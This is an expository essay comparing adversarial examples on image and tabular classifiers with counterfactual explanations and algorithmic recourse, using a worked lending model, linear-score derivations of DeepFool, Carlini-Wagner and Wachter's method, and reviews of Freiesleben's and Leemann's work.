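# Adversarial examples and algorithmic recourse as performative prediction

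## Classifiers, attacks on them, and advice to people they reject

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Algorithmic recourse is advice to a person whom a model has rejected on what to change to get a favourable answer next time. The two subjects developed separately, the first from concern about the reliability of software and the second from concern for people subject to automated decisions, but both involve searching for a small change to an input that changes a model's output. A younger field, performative prediction, studies models whose use changes the data they later receive, and a 2026 survey of that field proposed that it includes the other two. This proposal could clarify or blur the relation between an attack and a piece of advice, depending on a few distinctions that are easiest to see in a small example.

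### A lender's model

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a class based on the input's features, which are numbers such as a person's income or the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Many classifiers combine the features into a single score, then put inputs whose score reaches a threshold in one class and the rest in the other. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the assigned class changes.

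König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, work through a case small enough to do by hand. Their story concerns a closed psychiatric facility, which must decide whether a patient may spend a day outside and goes by a general risk score and a quick examination of the patient's mood. The same equations serve for a loan. Suppose a lender knows two things about each applicant: stable surplus income, c, which is what the person reliably has left after expenses, and an indicator from the credit file, e, which might summarise recent payments. What the lender would like to know and cannot see is the applicant's repayment capacity, y. The applicant repays if y is zero or more. The quantities hang together as follows:

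y = c + u

e = y + v

Here c, u and v are independent standard normal variables (each follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one). The term u represents everything besides surplus income that affects repayment, and v represents the noise in the credit file. Surplus income is therefore a cause of repayment capacity, and the credit indicator is an effect of that capacity.

Both c and e estimate y, with errors u and v of the same typical size, so the lender should weight them equally. The best guess at y is therefore their average, (c + e)/2, which is the score. Given c and e, repayment capacity follows a bell curve around the score with variance 1/2, so the chance of repayment is Φ((c + e)/√2), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. This chance is 50% when the score is 0, so the most accurate model accepts applicants who score at least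 0, and its decision boundary is the line e = −c. A more cautious lender that wanted an 80% chance of repayment would keep the same score and raise the threshold to about 0.6.

An applicant with c = −1 and e = −0.6 has a score of −0.8 and about a 13% chance of repaying, so the model rejects her.

The prediction is that she will not repay. The decision is what the lender does about it, usually a refusal, though the lender could also grant the loan at a higher interest rate. The true label is whether she would in fact repay. It can differ from the prediction, since roughly one in eight applicants with her figures would have repaid, and a lender that refuses all of them never learns which. Across the whole population, the model is right about five applicants in six, and no other rule that uses only c and e does better. Researchers use "outcome" for the prediction, the decision and the true label,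 sometimes for two of them in the same paper. This is harmless when a change to one also changes the others, but an adversarial example changes the prediction without changing the true label.

### Adversarial examples

The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). They wanted to understand what image-recognition networks had learned, not to attack them. For every network they studied and every image they tried, a computer search found a barely visible alteration that produced a wrong answer. In one display of randomly chosen pictures, the network labelled every altered copy an ostrich. These results contradicted the natural assumption that a good network would ignore changes too small to see, since such changes cannot alter what a picture shows.

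The networks tolerated random noise much better than alterations found by search. When the team added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, the networks still classified about half correctly. The alterations found by search were roughly a sixteenth of that size, yet they reduced accuracy to zero. A fair share of the altered images also fooled other networks that the team had trained from scratch on different data.

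*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation based on a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If every feature changes by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, every change raises the score. With n features whose weights have average absolute value m, the score rises by εmn. A photograph can have a hundred thousand features or more, so a change that is invisible at every pixel can move the score a long way.

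In their best-known demonstration, they changed each value in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, which matches the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The network classified the altered copy as a gibbon, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) recounts. With larger changes, the same method raised a linear classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99% when it had to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They were partly trying to fix the weakness, since adversarial examples that take little computation to make can also be used as training data.

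Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, lists several alternatives to this explanation, among them the view that networks pick up patterns that do predict the label but that people do not use. The definition of an adversarial example has changed less than the explanations. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still describes a natural-looking input, made by a small, deliberate change to a real one, that causes the model to give a wrong output. Calling the output "wrong" presupposes a true label, and the change does not affect that label, so the altered image of a panda still shows a panda.

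Combining many small changes does little against the lender's model above, because it has only two features. A tiny change helps only applicants who are already close to the boundary. An attack on a lender is more likely to be a false statement. Freiesleben imagines an applicant who claims two more pets than she has, to a bank whose model happens to reward pets. The change is small in the sense that the bank is unlikely to ask for proof.

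### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) started from the debate over whether the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. In their reading, it contained no legally binding right to one. Explanations are also difficult in practice, because the workings of a neural network are hard to convey to a layperson and companies prefer to keep them secret, partly so that customers cannot game the system.

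They proposed telling people which facts about themselves would have led to a different result, without explaining the model's workings. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that her income was £30,000 and that with £45,000 she would have received the loan. Ideally, such a counterfactual explanation describes the input closest to the person's own that would have received the desired prediction. It requires no knowledge of cause and effect in the world, because it describes only how the model responds.

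They hoped that such statements would help people to understand a decision, to contest it, and to see what they could change to do better in future. One statement will not always do all three. The three researchers trained a small neural network to predict first-year law-school grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, then searched for the smallest change to the inputs that would bring each student's predicted grade to the average. Once they had restricted race to the two values in the data, the changes for the black students in their examples included becoming white. This result is strong grounds for contesting the model, but it is useless as advice.

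*Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) made advice to rejected people a subject of its own. Ustun and colleagues define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering actionable features, such as income but not age or marital status. The word is now also used loosely for the advice itself. In the United States, a lender must send anyone it refuses a notice with the principal reason, but Ustun and colleagues point out that these notices often contain nothing a person can act on. They proposed adding a list of changes, any one of which would reverse the decision. In their invented example, a rejected applicant could go from five credit cards to three, cut her debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a savings account and a retirement account.

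They also intended the calculation for auditing. It can show that no permitted change will work for a particular person, as may happen when a model relies on age, and a lender or regulator can look for such people before the model is used. A stricter threshold can also take recourse away from people who had it under a looser one.

This definition does not require that following the advice make a person more likely to repay. Paying down debt plausibly has that effect, while opening two accounts and leaving them empty plausibly does not, though the model would approve the applicant in either case. In this respect, recourse resembles an adversarial example. Wachter and colleagues had already noted the similarity, calling the smallest change that makes an image classifier switch its answer "a counterfactual by a different name".

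### Performative prediction

The attacks and advice described so far assume a model that doesn't change. Ustun and colleagues define recourse in terms of a "fixed model". But lenders retrain their models on new data, including data about people who acted in response to the old model.

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that change what they predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in the founding paper, *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that judges an applicant risky and therefore charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a review with the same main title, trace the worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. Predictions can also come true because someone made them, as when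 a video site expects a visitor to like a video, displays it prominently and gets the click. Predictions may change the true labels, as in the bank example, or the features, as when applicants rearrange their finances to suit the model. Either way, the deployer, the institution that trains and uses the model, collects the altered data and trains the next model on them, a cycle that *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that one can always predict social events accurately, however the predictions influence the data, but also that such predictions are often undesirable.

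*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes both adversarial attacks and recourse as "achieving a different outcome by changing the input as little as possible". Both "can be seen as performative prediction" because the model in use affects which inputs an attacker produces or which changes rejected applicants carry out, and so shapes the data it then receives.

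In the survey's sentence, "outcome" has to mean the prediction, although the same survey later uses "(true) outcome" for the true label. Perdomo and colleagues use "outcome" for what the model tries to predict, which is the true label. The "desired outcome" of Ustun and colleagues is a favourable prediction, and the "desirable outcome" of Wachter and colleagues is, in their main example, the loan itself. The survey's sentence fits the panda, the invented pets and the repaid debt equally well if "outcome" means the prediction, but it fits only the repaid debt if "outcome" means the true label, because the panda was a panda all along and claiming to have pets does not make the applicant better able to repay.

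## The search for the smallest change that alters a prediction

If "outcome" means the prediction, an attacker and an adviser give a computer nearly the same job: start from an input x and find a nearby input x′ for which the model's output is the desired one. Following Freiesleben, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, write the job as choosing the x′ that minimises

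d₁(x, x′) + λ · d₂(f(x′), t)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the new input and t is the output the searcher wants. The distance d₁ measures how far the input has moved, d₂ is a penalty for missing t, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the distance. If the penalty is infinite for every miss, the problem reduces to finding the smallest change that produces the desired prediction.

### The solution for a linear score

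With a linear score, this problem has a one-line solution. Write the score as f(x) = w·x + b, where w lists the weights, w·x multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant. The model accepts an applicant whose score is at least 0. Moving the input by δ changes the score by w·δ, so a rejected applicant needs a δ for which w·δ = −f(x). Measure the size of a change by its straight-line length, ‖δ‖. Among all changes of a given length, the one that points in the direction of w raises the score most, so the shortest sufficient change is a multiple of w. Only one multiple closes the gap exactly:

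δ = −f(x)w/‖w‖²

Geometrically, the applicant takes the perpendicular path to the decision boundary, and its length is |f(x)|/‖w‖.

The lender's score is the average of surplus income c and the credit indicator e, so both weights are 1/2 and ‖w‖² is 1/2. The rejected applicant has c = −1 and e = −0.6, which gives a score of −0.8. The formula raises each feature by 0.8, to c = −0.2 and e = 0.2. Her score is then 0, and the model accepts her. The calculation is the same whether she makes these changes with a better job and a year of prompt payments or with a forged payslip and a doctored credit file.

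### Three methods that take the same step

*DeepFool* (2015), by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, describes an attack that applies this formula repeatedly. For a linear classifier with several classes, one step to the nearest boundary is enough. A neural network has curved boundaries, so DeepFool replaces the network with its best linear approximation around the current input, takes the step that would reach the boundary if the approximation were exact, and repeats from the new point until the predicted class changes. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that this procedure is not guaranteed to find the smallest change for a neural network, although it works very well in practice.

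Wachter and colleagues approached the same point from the side of explanation. Their method tolerates a miss but charges for its square. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, put it in the form

minimise (f(x′) − s)² + λ‖x′ − x‖²

where s is the score to aim for and λ now multiplies the distance. With a linear score, setting the derivative to zero gives

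δ = m·w/(‖w‖² + λ), where m = s − f(x)

The number m is the gap between the applicant's score and the target. The direction is again that of w, but the step closes only a fraction ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² + λ) of the gap. For the applicant, with a target of 0, a λ of 0.5 raises each feature by 0.4, which is half of what she needs. A λ of 0.01 raises each by about 0.784. Every positive λ leaves her slightly short, and the step equals DeepFool's only in the limit as λ goes to 0. Wachter and colleagues dealt with this by solving the problem again and again with a growing weight on the miss until the result was close enough. (In their notation λ is that weight, so it has to grow. In the version of Pawelczyk and colleagues it has to shrink, although their text still tells the reader to increase it.)

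The preprint by Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) gives a different formula, stating that the target is reached exactly at λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1). This is wrong because the derivation lost a factor of 1/λ. Suppose the lender uses the sum of the two features as the score instead of their average, which leaves the decision boundary where it was. Then ‖w‖² is 2, the formula gives λ = 2, and the applicant moves only to (−0.6, −0.2), halfway to the boundary. With the average as the score, the formula gives λ = −1, which rewards distance instead of penalising it, and the problem no longer has a minimum. The published version drops the formula and correctly states the equivalence as a limit.

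The third attack in the group, from Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), searches for the smallest change to an image that produces a chosen class and leaves every pixel within its valid range. The requirement on the class is hard to handle directly, so Carlini and Wagner replace it with a penalty equal to the amount by which the chosen class's score trails the highest score among the other classes. The penalty is zero once the chosen class leads. From then on, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* explains, the search only has to make the change smaller.

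For a linear model with two classes, Pawelczyk and colleagues derive the step δ = q·w, where q is the weight on this penalty. The step matches the other two methods when q = m/‖w‖², which is 1.6 for the applicant. A weight of 1 raises each feature by only 0.5 and leaves her score at −0.3. Any weight above 1.6 takes her exactly to the boundary, because the penalty is zero beyond it. Carlini and Wagner's penalty therefore reaches the target at a finite weight, whereas the squared penalty reaches it only in the limit. On a linear model, the attack and the explanation move the input along the same line and differ only in how far their settings move it.

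### How similar the results are on real data

Pawelczyk and colleagues then compared the methods on three data sets common in recourse research. Adult holds records of 48,842 people, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers 10,000 criminal defendants, with a prediction about release on bail, and German Credit covers 1,000 credit applications. On each data set the team trained a logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability, and a small neural network. The models' accuracy ranged from 71% to 85%. The team used two counterfactual methods and three attacks to compute changes that would turn unfavourable predictions in the test data into favourable ones.

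Three of these five methods are the ones just described, which follow the gradient of the score. The other two search for realistic inputs using a generative model, a network trained to compress each record into a short code and to turn codes back into plausible records. They look for the nearest code whose decoded record gets the desired prediction. One, C-CHVAE, comes from the literature on counterfactual explanations, and the other, natural adversarial examples, comes from the literature on attacks. Pawelczyk and colleagues proved that the two solve the same problem if they share a generative model and C-CHVAE holds no feature fixed.

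The team first measured similarity as the share of people for whom two methods gave nearly the same result. They counted a match if the typical difference per feature was below 0.02, 0.05 or 0.1, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. Wachter's method matched DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack well even at the stricter thresholds, and the generative methods matched each other better than they matched the rest. The second measure was a rank correlation, which is 1 if two methods put the features in the same order by how much they change them and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The averages were as follows.

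| Data and model | Gradient-based attack and Wachter's method | Natural adversarial examples and C-CHVAE | Attack and counterfactual method from different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 0.88–0.91 | 0.94 | 0.57–0.68 |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.93–0.97 | 1.00 | 0.65–0.71 |
| Adult, logistic regression | 0.92–0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80–0.86 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.92–0.93 | 0.98 | 0.63–0.74 |
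| German Credit, logistic regression | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.44–0.57 |
| German Credit, neural network | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99 | 0.71–0.72 |

The team reports that the best match within each family lies between 0.90 and 1.00. In every row, each attack resembled the counterfactual method with a similar design more than the one with a different design. Someone who saw only the altered records could probably guess whether a generative model was used, but would have little basis for guessing whether the purpose was to deceive the predictive model or to advise a person.

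The experiment's design explains part of this agreement. To make the comparison fair, Pawelczyk and colleagues let the counterfactual methods change every feature, including age, race and sex where the data contained them. Ruling out such changes is one of the main practical differences between recourse and attacks. The researchers also gave the two generative methods the same decoder, although natural adversarial examples were originally produced with a different kind of generative model, and they used straight-line distance throughout, which Wachter and colleagues had advised against for explanations. The results therefore show that the two kinds of method agree when the constraints that usually distinguish them are removed, but not how often a lender's actual advice would coincide with an attack.

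### What counts as a small change

*Countering Overfitting with Counterfactual Examples* (2025), a paper on training methods, describes adversarial and counterfactual examples as strictly related but divergent in their goals, since attackers want to jeopardise the model, whereas people generate counterfactuals to understand it. These goals enter the formula only through the choice of d₁, because a change that is small for an attacker's purposes can be large for an applicant's.

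An attacker who alters a photograph usually wants nobody to notice, so it helps to spread the change over all the pixels. Minimising the straight-line distance favours such changes, as does minimising the maximum distance, which counts only the largest change to any single feature. For advice, the same spreading is a nuisance. If a model used a hundred equally weighted features, the shortest straight-line change would require the applicant to adjust all hundred by a little. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommended adding up the absolute changes, after dividing each by how much the feature typically varies in the population. Minimising this sum favours sparse answers, which alter few features.

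The choice of distance matters even with two features. In the lender's population, the credit indicator varies √3 times as much as surplus income, so a given change in it counts as smaller under the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommended. The smallest change under that distance leaves income alone and raises the credit indicator by 1.6, from −0.6 to 1. Under the straight-line distance, the smallest change raises each feature by 0.8. Both changes end on the decision boundary, but an applicant would have to do quite different things to make them.

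Recourse must also be limited to changes that people can make. Ustun and colleagues minimise a cost over a set of permitted actions, and for linear models they solve the problem exactly with integer programming, a technique for optimising over choices that come in discrete steps. Leemann and colleagues point out that this fits the common formula if d₁ is infinite for every forbidden change. Suppose the applicant can raise her income but cannot directly change the credit indicator. The formula for δ still works if w keeps only the weights of the features she can change, and she now needs an extra 1.6 of income, which takes her from the 16th percentile of the population to the 73rd. This calculation assumes that the indicator stays fixed as her income rises, which causal approaches to recourse do not take for granted. Percentiles are also a common way to measure effort, on the assumption that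 overtaking half the population is harder than overtaking a tenth of it, whatever the units.

Vorobeychik (2023) argues in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning* that sparsity and feasible action matter in adversarial attacks as well as in recourse. Attacks that change only a few features have a long history, and Carlini and Wagner designed one version of their attack to minimise the number of altered pixels. Attackers are also limited in what they can change. A malware writer cannot change the parts of the program that do the damage, and a forger can only alter documents that the bank does not check. Vorobeychik adds that each field's usual distance measure is based more on convention than on analysis of what attackers or applicants can do. Early work on security tended to use the sum of changes or the straight-line distance, while research on images settled on the straight-line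 distance or the largest single change.

This objection is right that the mathematics alone does not distinguish an attack from advice. The same constraint can appear in both, and Leemann and colleagues conclude that the way the algorithms are implemented gives no precise distinction. But the reasons for the constraint differ. An attacker leaves a feature alone because changing it would expose or spoil the attack, while an adviser does so because the person cannot change it or should not have to. A lender that wants to give useful advice therefore has to find out what applicants can do, which someone trying to fool an image classifier does not need to know.

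### Attacks that do not look for the smallest change

Many attacks fix a budget ε in advance and look for the most damaging change within it, rather than the smallest change that works. In Vorobeychik's notation, such an attack minimises the gap between the model's prediction and the attacker's target while keeping the cost of the change at or below ε. An attacker without a particular target instead maximises the model's error. The usual technique is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step in the direction that helps most and moves the result back within the budget if it has left it.

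When the score is linear and each feature can change by at most ε, the best move is to change every feature by the full ε in the helpful direction, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with the panda. With ε = 0.5, the applicant moves to (−0.5, −0.1), where her score is −0.3 and the model still rejects her. With ε = 1, she moves further than necessary, to (0, 0.4), where her score is 0.2. The smallest ε that works is 0.8, but an attacker has no reason to look for it if changes of size 1 are equally invisible.

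The two versions of the problem are closely related, since one can swap the objective and the constraint, or combine them in a weighted sum, as Vorobeychik notes. Leemann and colleagues fit the budget version into the common formula by making d₁ infinite outside the budget, and presumably zero inside it. But a distance that treats all permitted changes alike no longer favors small ones. Kehrenberg and colleagues say that attackers change the input "as little as possible", which is accurate for DeepFool and for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but fixed-budget attacks only keep the change within a limit.

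Leemann and colleagues tested three recourse methods and three attacks, including one based on projected gradient descent, on four data sets about law-school admission, credit and criminal justice. The attacks usually produced larger changes, since an attack only has to stay reasonably close to the original input. Recourse methods try to keep the change as small as possible because a person will have to make it. One of them, DiCE, also looks for several different solutions so that people can choose the one that suits them, whereas an attacker needs only one.

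### Why the smallest change is fragile

A search for the smallest change stops as soon as the prediction changes, which puts the result on the decision boundary or just across it. The applicant who follows the straight-line advice ends up with c = −0.2, e = 0.2 and a score of exactly 0. If her income turns out 0.01 lower, her score is −0.005 and the model rejects her again. When small disturbances are as likely to raise the score as to lower it, about half of the people who follow such advice exactly will still be rejected.

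Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, proved that when advice recommends the change requiring the least effort, there is, for every ε above zero, a person within ε of the applicant for whom the same advice would fail. Their theorem requires that larger changes take strictly more effort, that anyone who can make a change can also make a fraction of it, and that unobserved influences on the features are additive. The last condition holds automatically when the features do not affect one another.

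Suppose the advice worked for everyone sufficiently close to her, including people who start out slightly worse off. After making the full change, one of these people would land exactly where she would after a slightly smaller change. That smaller change would then be enough for her, so the original advice did not give her the smallest change that works.

Attackers have the same problem. DeepFool can stop on the boundary itself, so its inventors multiply the final change by a constant slightly above 1 to push the input across, as the review *Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes. Carlini and Wagner's penalty has an optional margin, κ, by which the chosen class must lead. When κ is zero, any further slight disturbance may undo the attack, according to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). Attackers lose little by adding a margin as long as the change remains unnoticed.

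A margin means more work for applicants, but they also need it more, because advice takes time to carry out. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues imagine a bank that promises someone a loan if they increase their savings by a given amount. By the time the person has done so, their working hours have fallen slightly and the model still predicts a default. The bank could grant the loan anyway, but this may harm both the bank and the borrower if the prediction is right. If the bank breaks its promise, the person has made the effort for nothing.

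Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose advice that works for everyone within a chosen distance ε of the applicant. An earlier workshop version of their paper showed that this advice is easy to compute for a linear model whose features can be changed independently. If ε is a straight-line distance, one calculates ordinary recourse as though the threshold were ε‖w‖ higher than the one the lender uses. To protect the applicant against disturbances of up to 0.1, the advice has to aim for a score of about 0.07 instead of 0. Each feature then has to rise by 0.87 instead of 0.8, about 9% more effort.

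For other models, this kind of protection may be impossible. The workshop paper gives the example of a classifier that accepts and rejects people in alternating stripes, each narrower than the disturbances that the advice has to withstand. Every applicant has recourse, because a small change is enough to reach an accepting stripe, but none has robust recourse, because a disturbance could move them out of it.

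Robust recourse, where it exists, requires the applicant to go past the decision boundary by some margin, which means making a larger change. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest shifting part of this burden to the deployer, who can train the model to rely more on features that people can change and to behave almost linearly around each input. Both make robust recourse easier to find but may reduce accuracy. But a margin chosen for fluctuations in the applicant's own figures does not protect her if the lender retrains the model while she is saving and the boundary moves.

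## Whether a wrong label separates attacks from recourse

An attacker and an adviser can run the same search and find the same altered input, so researchers have proposed other ways to tell attacks from advice. Some use the distance measure, others the meaning of the features or the purpose of the search. Freiesleben instead asks whether the new prediction is correct. This test works well for images but less well for people.

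### Distance, meaning and purpose

Wachter and colleagues considered attacks to be counterfactuals and attributed the practical difference to distance. They objected that the standard attacks used inappropriate distance measures and mostly made small changes to many variables. According to Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, Wachter and colleagues also held that altered images do not describe possible worlds, because they lie outside the space of real images.

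Browne and Swift reject both points. Some attacks change a single pixel, the sparsest possible change, and anyone can see which pixel it is. One well-chosen pixel is usually enough to make the network give a wrong answer. As for possible worlds, people see edited pictures every day, and altered images have fooled networks even after being printed and photographed with a poor camera.

Browne and Swift's own explanation is that a counterfactual explains a decision only if its features mean something to the person who hears it. A rejected applicant learns something from hearing that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, because people know what income is, but they learn little from hearing that a picture of a building would have been labelled differently if one pixel had been redder. Browne and Swift think counterfactuals could explain image classifiers too if researchers learned to interpret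 a network's internal features. In their invented example, a network would have labelled the picture "car" if a neuron that usually responds to hubcaps had been more active.

This accounts for why some counterfactuals explain a decision and others do not, but it does not identify which ones are attacks. The number of pets on a loan application is as easy to understand as income, and an applicant who claims two more pets than they own still deceives the bank. Freiesleben adds that researchers have built attacks on tables of personal data by changing features that experts consider irrelevant, and that others have produced apparently meaningful counterfactual explanations for images. He also argues that if Browne and Swift were right, people studying attacks on tables would have borrowed existing methods for generating explanations. That is weaker evidence, since researchers develop new methods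 for many reasons.

Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, say that the two terms are "not interchangeable" because an attacker wants a change that nobody notices, while an applicant needs a few feasible changes that would leave her looking like a real person in the data. They acknowledge that one-pixel attacks are an exception.

Freiesleben replies that the aims can overlap. An applicant may want a counterfactual because she means to deceive the bank, and an attacker may prefer realistic inputs because they attract less notice. He thinks a proper definition should not depend on anyone's intentions. That requirement would rule out many useful distinctions, such as the one between a lie and a mistake. But a lender cannot see an applicant's intentions, and its profit or loss on a loan depends on whether she repays, so it has good reason to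 prefer a distinction based on the true label.

### The perfect classifier

Verma and colleagues came close to such a distinction when they wrote that attackers often aim for a "highly-confident misclassification", but they treated this as one aim among several. Freiesleben makes misclassification part of the definition. His argument goes as follows:

1. Imagine a classifier that assigns the true label to every input that has one.
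2. The usual search still works on this classifier. Starting from a picture of a 3, it can find the most similar picture that the classifier calls a 9.
3. That picture really does show a 9, so nobody has fooled the classifier.
4. The classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples.
5. If one term applies to this classifier and the other does not, the two terms cannot mean the same thing.

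The third and fourth steps assume that an adversarial example must be misclassified, which is the point in dispute. Someone who applied the term to any nearby input with a different prediction could answer that the perfect classifier has plenty of adversarial examples, all of them harmless. Freiesleben's reply essentially appeals to usage. He argues that nobody would call a correctly classified input adversarial, because it would be useless for an attack. He is right about how most people use the word, and the perfect classifier illustrates this usage well, but it would not persuade someone who uses the word differently.

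His definitions start from a model f, an input x and a distance d. An alternative to x is any input x′ for which f(x′) ≠ f(x). Then:

- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x.
- An adversarial is an alternative that is closer to x than some limit ε and misclassified, so that f(x′) differs from the true label of x′.

A counterfactual explanation presents a counterfactual in a form that a person can understand. The model's label for the counterfactual may be right or wrong. If the label is wrong and the counterfactual is less than ε from the original input, it is also an adversarial example. Such inputs can help an applicant contest a decision or an engineer find bugs.

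With only two classes, an adversarial example's true label must be the class the model originally predicted. If the lender was right to reject an applicant, an adversarial version of her application gets her the loan although she will not repay it. This seems to fit the applicant with the invented pets, who gets the loan, in Freiesleben's words, "even though none of her properties have changed".

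The definitions also differ in how close the new input has to be to the original. An explanation needs the closest alternative, because unnecessary changes can mislead. Suppose a higher income is the smallest change that would have got a woman her loan, but the bank shows her the record of a man with that income. She could reasonably conclude that gender was part of the reason, even if the model ignores it. An attacker only has to stay within ε, and may gain by going further than the smallest change that works, since inputs well past the decision boundary are more likely to fool other models too. Freiesleben considers this difference less important than the one over misclassification, because an alternative that is slightly too far away may still explain something, while a correctly classified input is not an attack.

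Formulas for adversarial examples often omit the requirement that the new label be wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues write that adversarial attacks cause a classifier to misclassify, but their equation defines an attack only as the smallest change that alters the prediction. Their recourse equation contains the same condition but minimizes the cost of an action instead of the size of a change. By Freiesleben's definition, the attack equation describes counterfactuals, and it yields an adversarial example only when the new prediction is wrong.

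### Why the search finds errors in images

Attacks on image classifiers usually produce a wrong label. Freiesleben says they do this "more or less by accident", because the search never uses the true label, and he tries to explain why it happens so often.

There are far more possible images than any training set can cover. A greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels, a common format for handwritten digits, can take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ forms if each pixel has 256 levels of brightness. A classifier assigns every image to one of ten digits, but it does well on images that resemble its training data and has to extrapolate on the rest. Pictures of real 3s and real 9s are far apart, so a small change to a 3 that changes the prediction is unlikely to produce a real 9. It is more likely to produce an image that still looks like a 3 to a person but is unlike anything in the training data, where the classifier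 is unreliable.

Tables of personal data usually have fewer features, with simpler dependencies between them. Models of such data often extrapolate better, partly because their designers can build in background knowledge. Distance measures that favour changing only a few features also tend to preserve the relations between features, and many recourse methods require the result to resemble a real record. So when a method finds the nearest input with a favourable prediction, that prediction is more likely to be correct.

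Freiesleben doubts that a better measure of distance would solve the problem for images, though he leaves the question open. The best-known adversarial images look almost identical to the originals, so any sensible measure would count them as close, and the search would still find them. He suspects that the networks have not learned the concepts people use to tell objects apart, which would also explain why a search that works tolerably on tables does so badly on photographs.

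He admits that his definition requires true labels, which are expensive to obtain or unknown. As a possible substitute, he suggests treating adversarial examples as small changes to causally irrelevant features that unjustly influence the prediction. That would require at least some knowledge of what causes what, which is hard to get, and cause and effect may be the wrong terms for pixels.

### Recourse that convinces a bank's experts

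Leemann and colleagues turned Freiesleben's distinction into a requirement for good advice. They start from the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right not to be subject to legally significant decisions based solely on automated processing. In their example, a bank's model produces a score, but human experts make the final decision and may overrule the model. Advice that only improves the score could therefore leave an applicant rejected again.

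They treat the experts' decision as the true label, y(x), and define recourse as any x′ that is close to x and changes the model's prediction. Recourse is non-adversarial if f(x′) = y(x′), meaning that the experts agree with the new prediction. Because x′ does not have to be the closest such point, every adversarial example counts as recourse under these definitions. The task is then to find recourse that is not also an adversarial example.

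Leemann and colleagues describe non-adversarial recourse as changing both the prediction and the true label. This is accurate for an applicant the model correctly rejected. But if the experts would have approved an applicant's original application, only the prediction has to change.

To find out how often existing methods meet this standard, the team simulated the experts. For each of four data sets, they set aside some of the training records, and a simulated committee judged any new record by majority vote among the five most similar of these. The committee used only some of the features, such as five of the 19 in German Credit and two of the four in the law-school data. The team then trained a small neural network on the remaining records, with the committee's verdicts as labels and every feature as input, so the network could rely on information that the committee did not use.

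They used three recourse methods and three attacks to alter records until the network approved them, then checked whether the committee approved them too. If not, the simulated applicant went 10% further in the same direction and tried again, up to five times. By the fifth retry, the change was about 1.6 times its original size.

The recourse methods did not consistently outperform the attacks. The two best performers were usually DiCE, a recourse method, and projected gradient descent, an attack. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack often did better than the recourse method of Wachter and colleagues. This is probably because the attacks' larger changes moved the records further past the network's decision boundary, and so more often past the committee's as well. Leemann and colleagues suspect that recourse methods put too much weight on minimising effort.

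The team also tried to direct the changes towards features that matter to the committee. Their theory concerns a linear model fitted to noisy labels. A feature with a large estimated weight probably affects the true label, while one with a small weight may be mere noise. They measured the share of a change that falls on relevant features and worked out which costs would make this share as large as possible on average. When the size of the whole change is its straight-line length, the best cost for a feature is proportional to

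|β̂| / p

where β̂ is the feature's estimated weight and p is the probability that the feature is relevant. Features that are probably noise become expensive to change, and the search tends to leave them alone.

This weighting usually gave the best results of the cost functions tested, but the gains were small. For DiCE on the law-school data, the differences were not statistically significant. The worst results came from putting a low penalty on changes to features the model hardly used.

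Changing the model made more difference. Leemann and colleagues flipped the labels of a random quarter of the records and trained a logistic regression on the altered data. They chose logistic regression because noisy labels cannot make its straight decision boundary jagged. Accuracy fell by only 1.5% to 5%, but the recourse became clearly more adversarial across data sets and methods. Training a model to withstand attacks helped considerably on the law-school data and less on the others. They conclude that the choice of model often matters more than the cost function or whether the method was originally designed for attacks or for recourse.

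Part of this conclusion follows from the definition. If the model agreed with the committee about every input, it would be Freiesleben's perfect classifier and no recourse could be adversarial, so a more accurate model should produce fewer disagreements. The small effect of the type of method is more surprising. Whether an altered record is an adversarial example depends on the record and the model, so it can't be determined from the algorithm alone.

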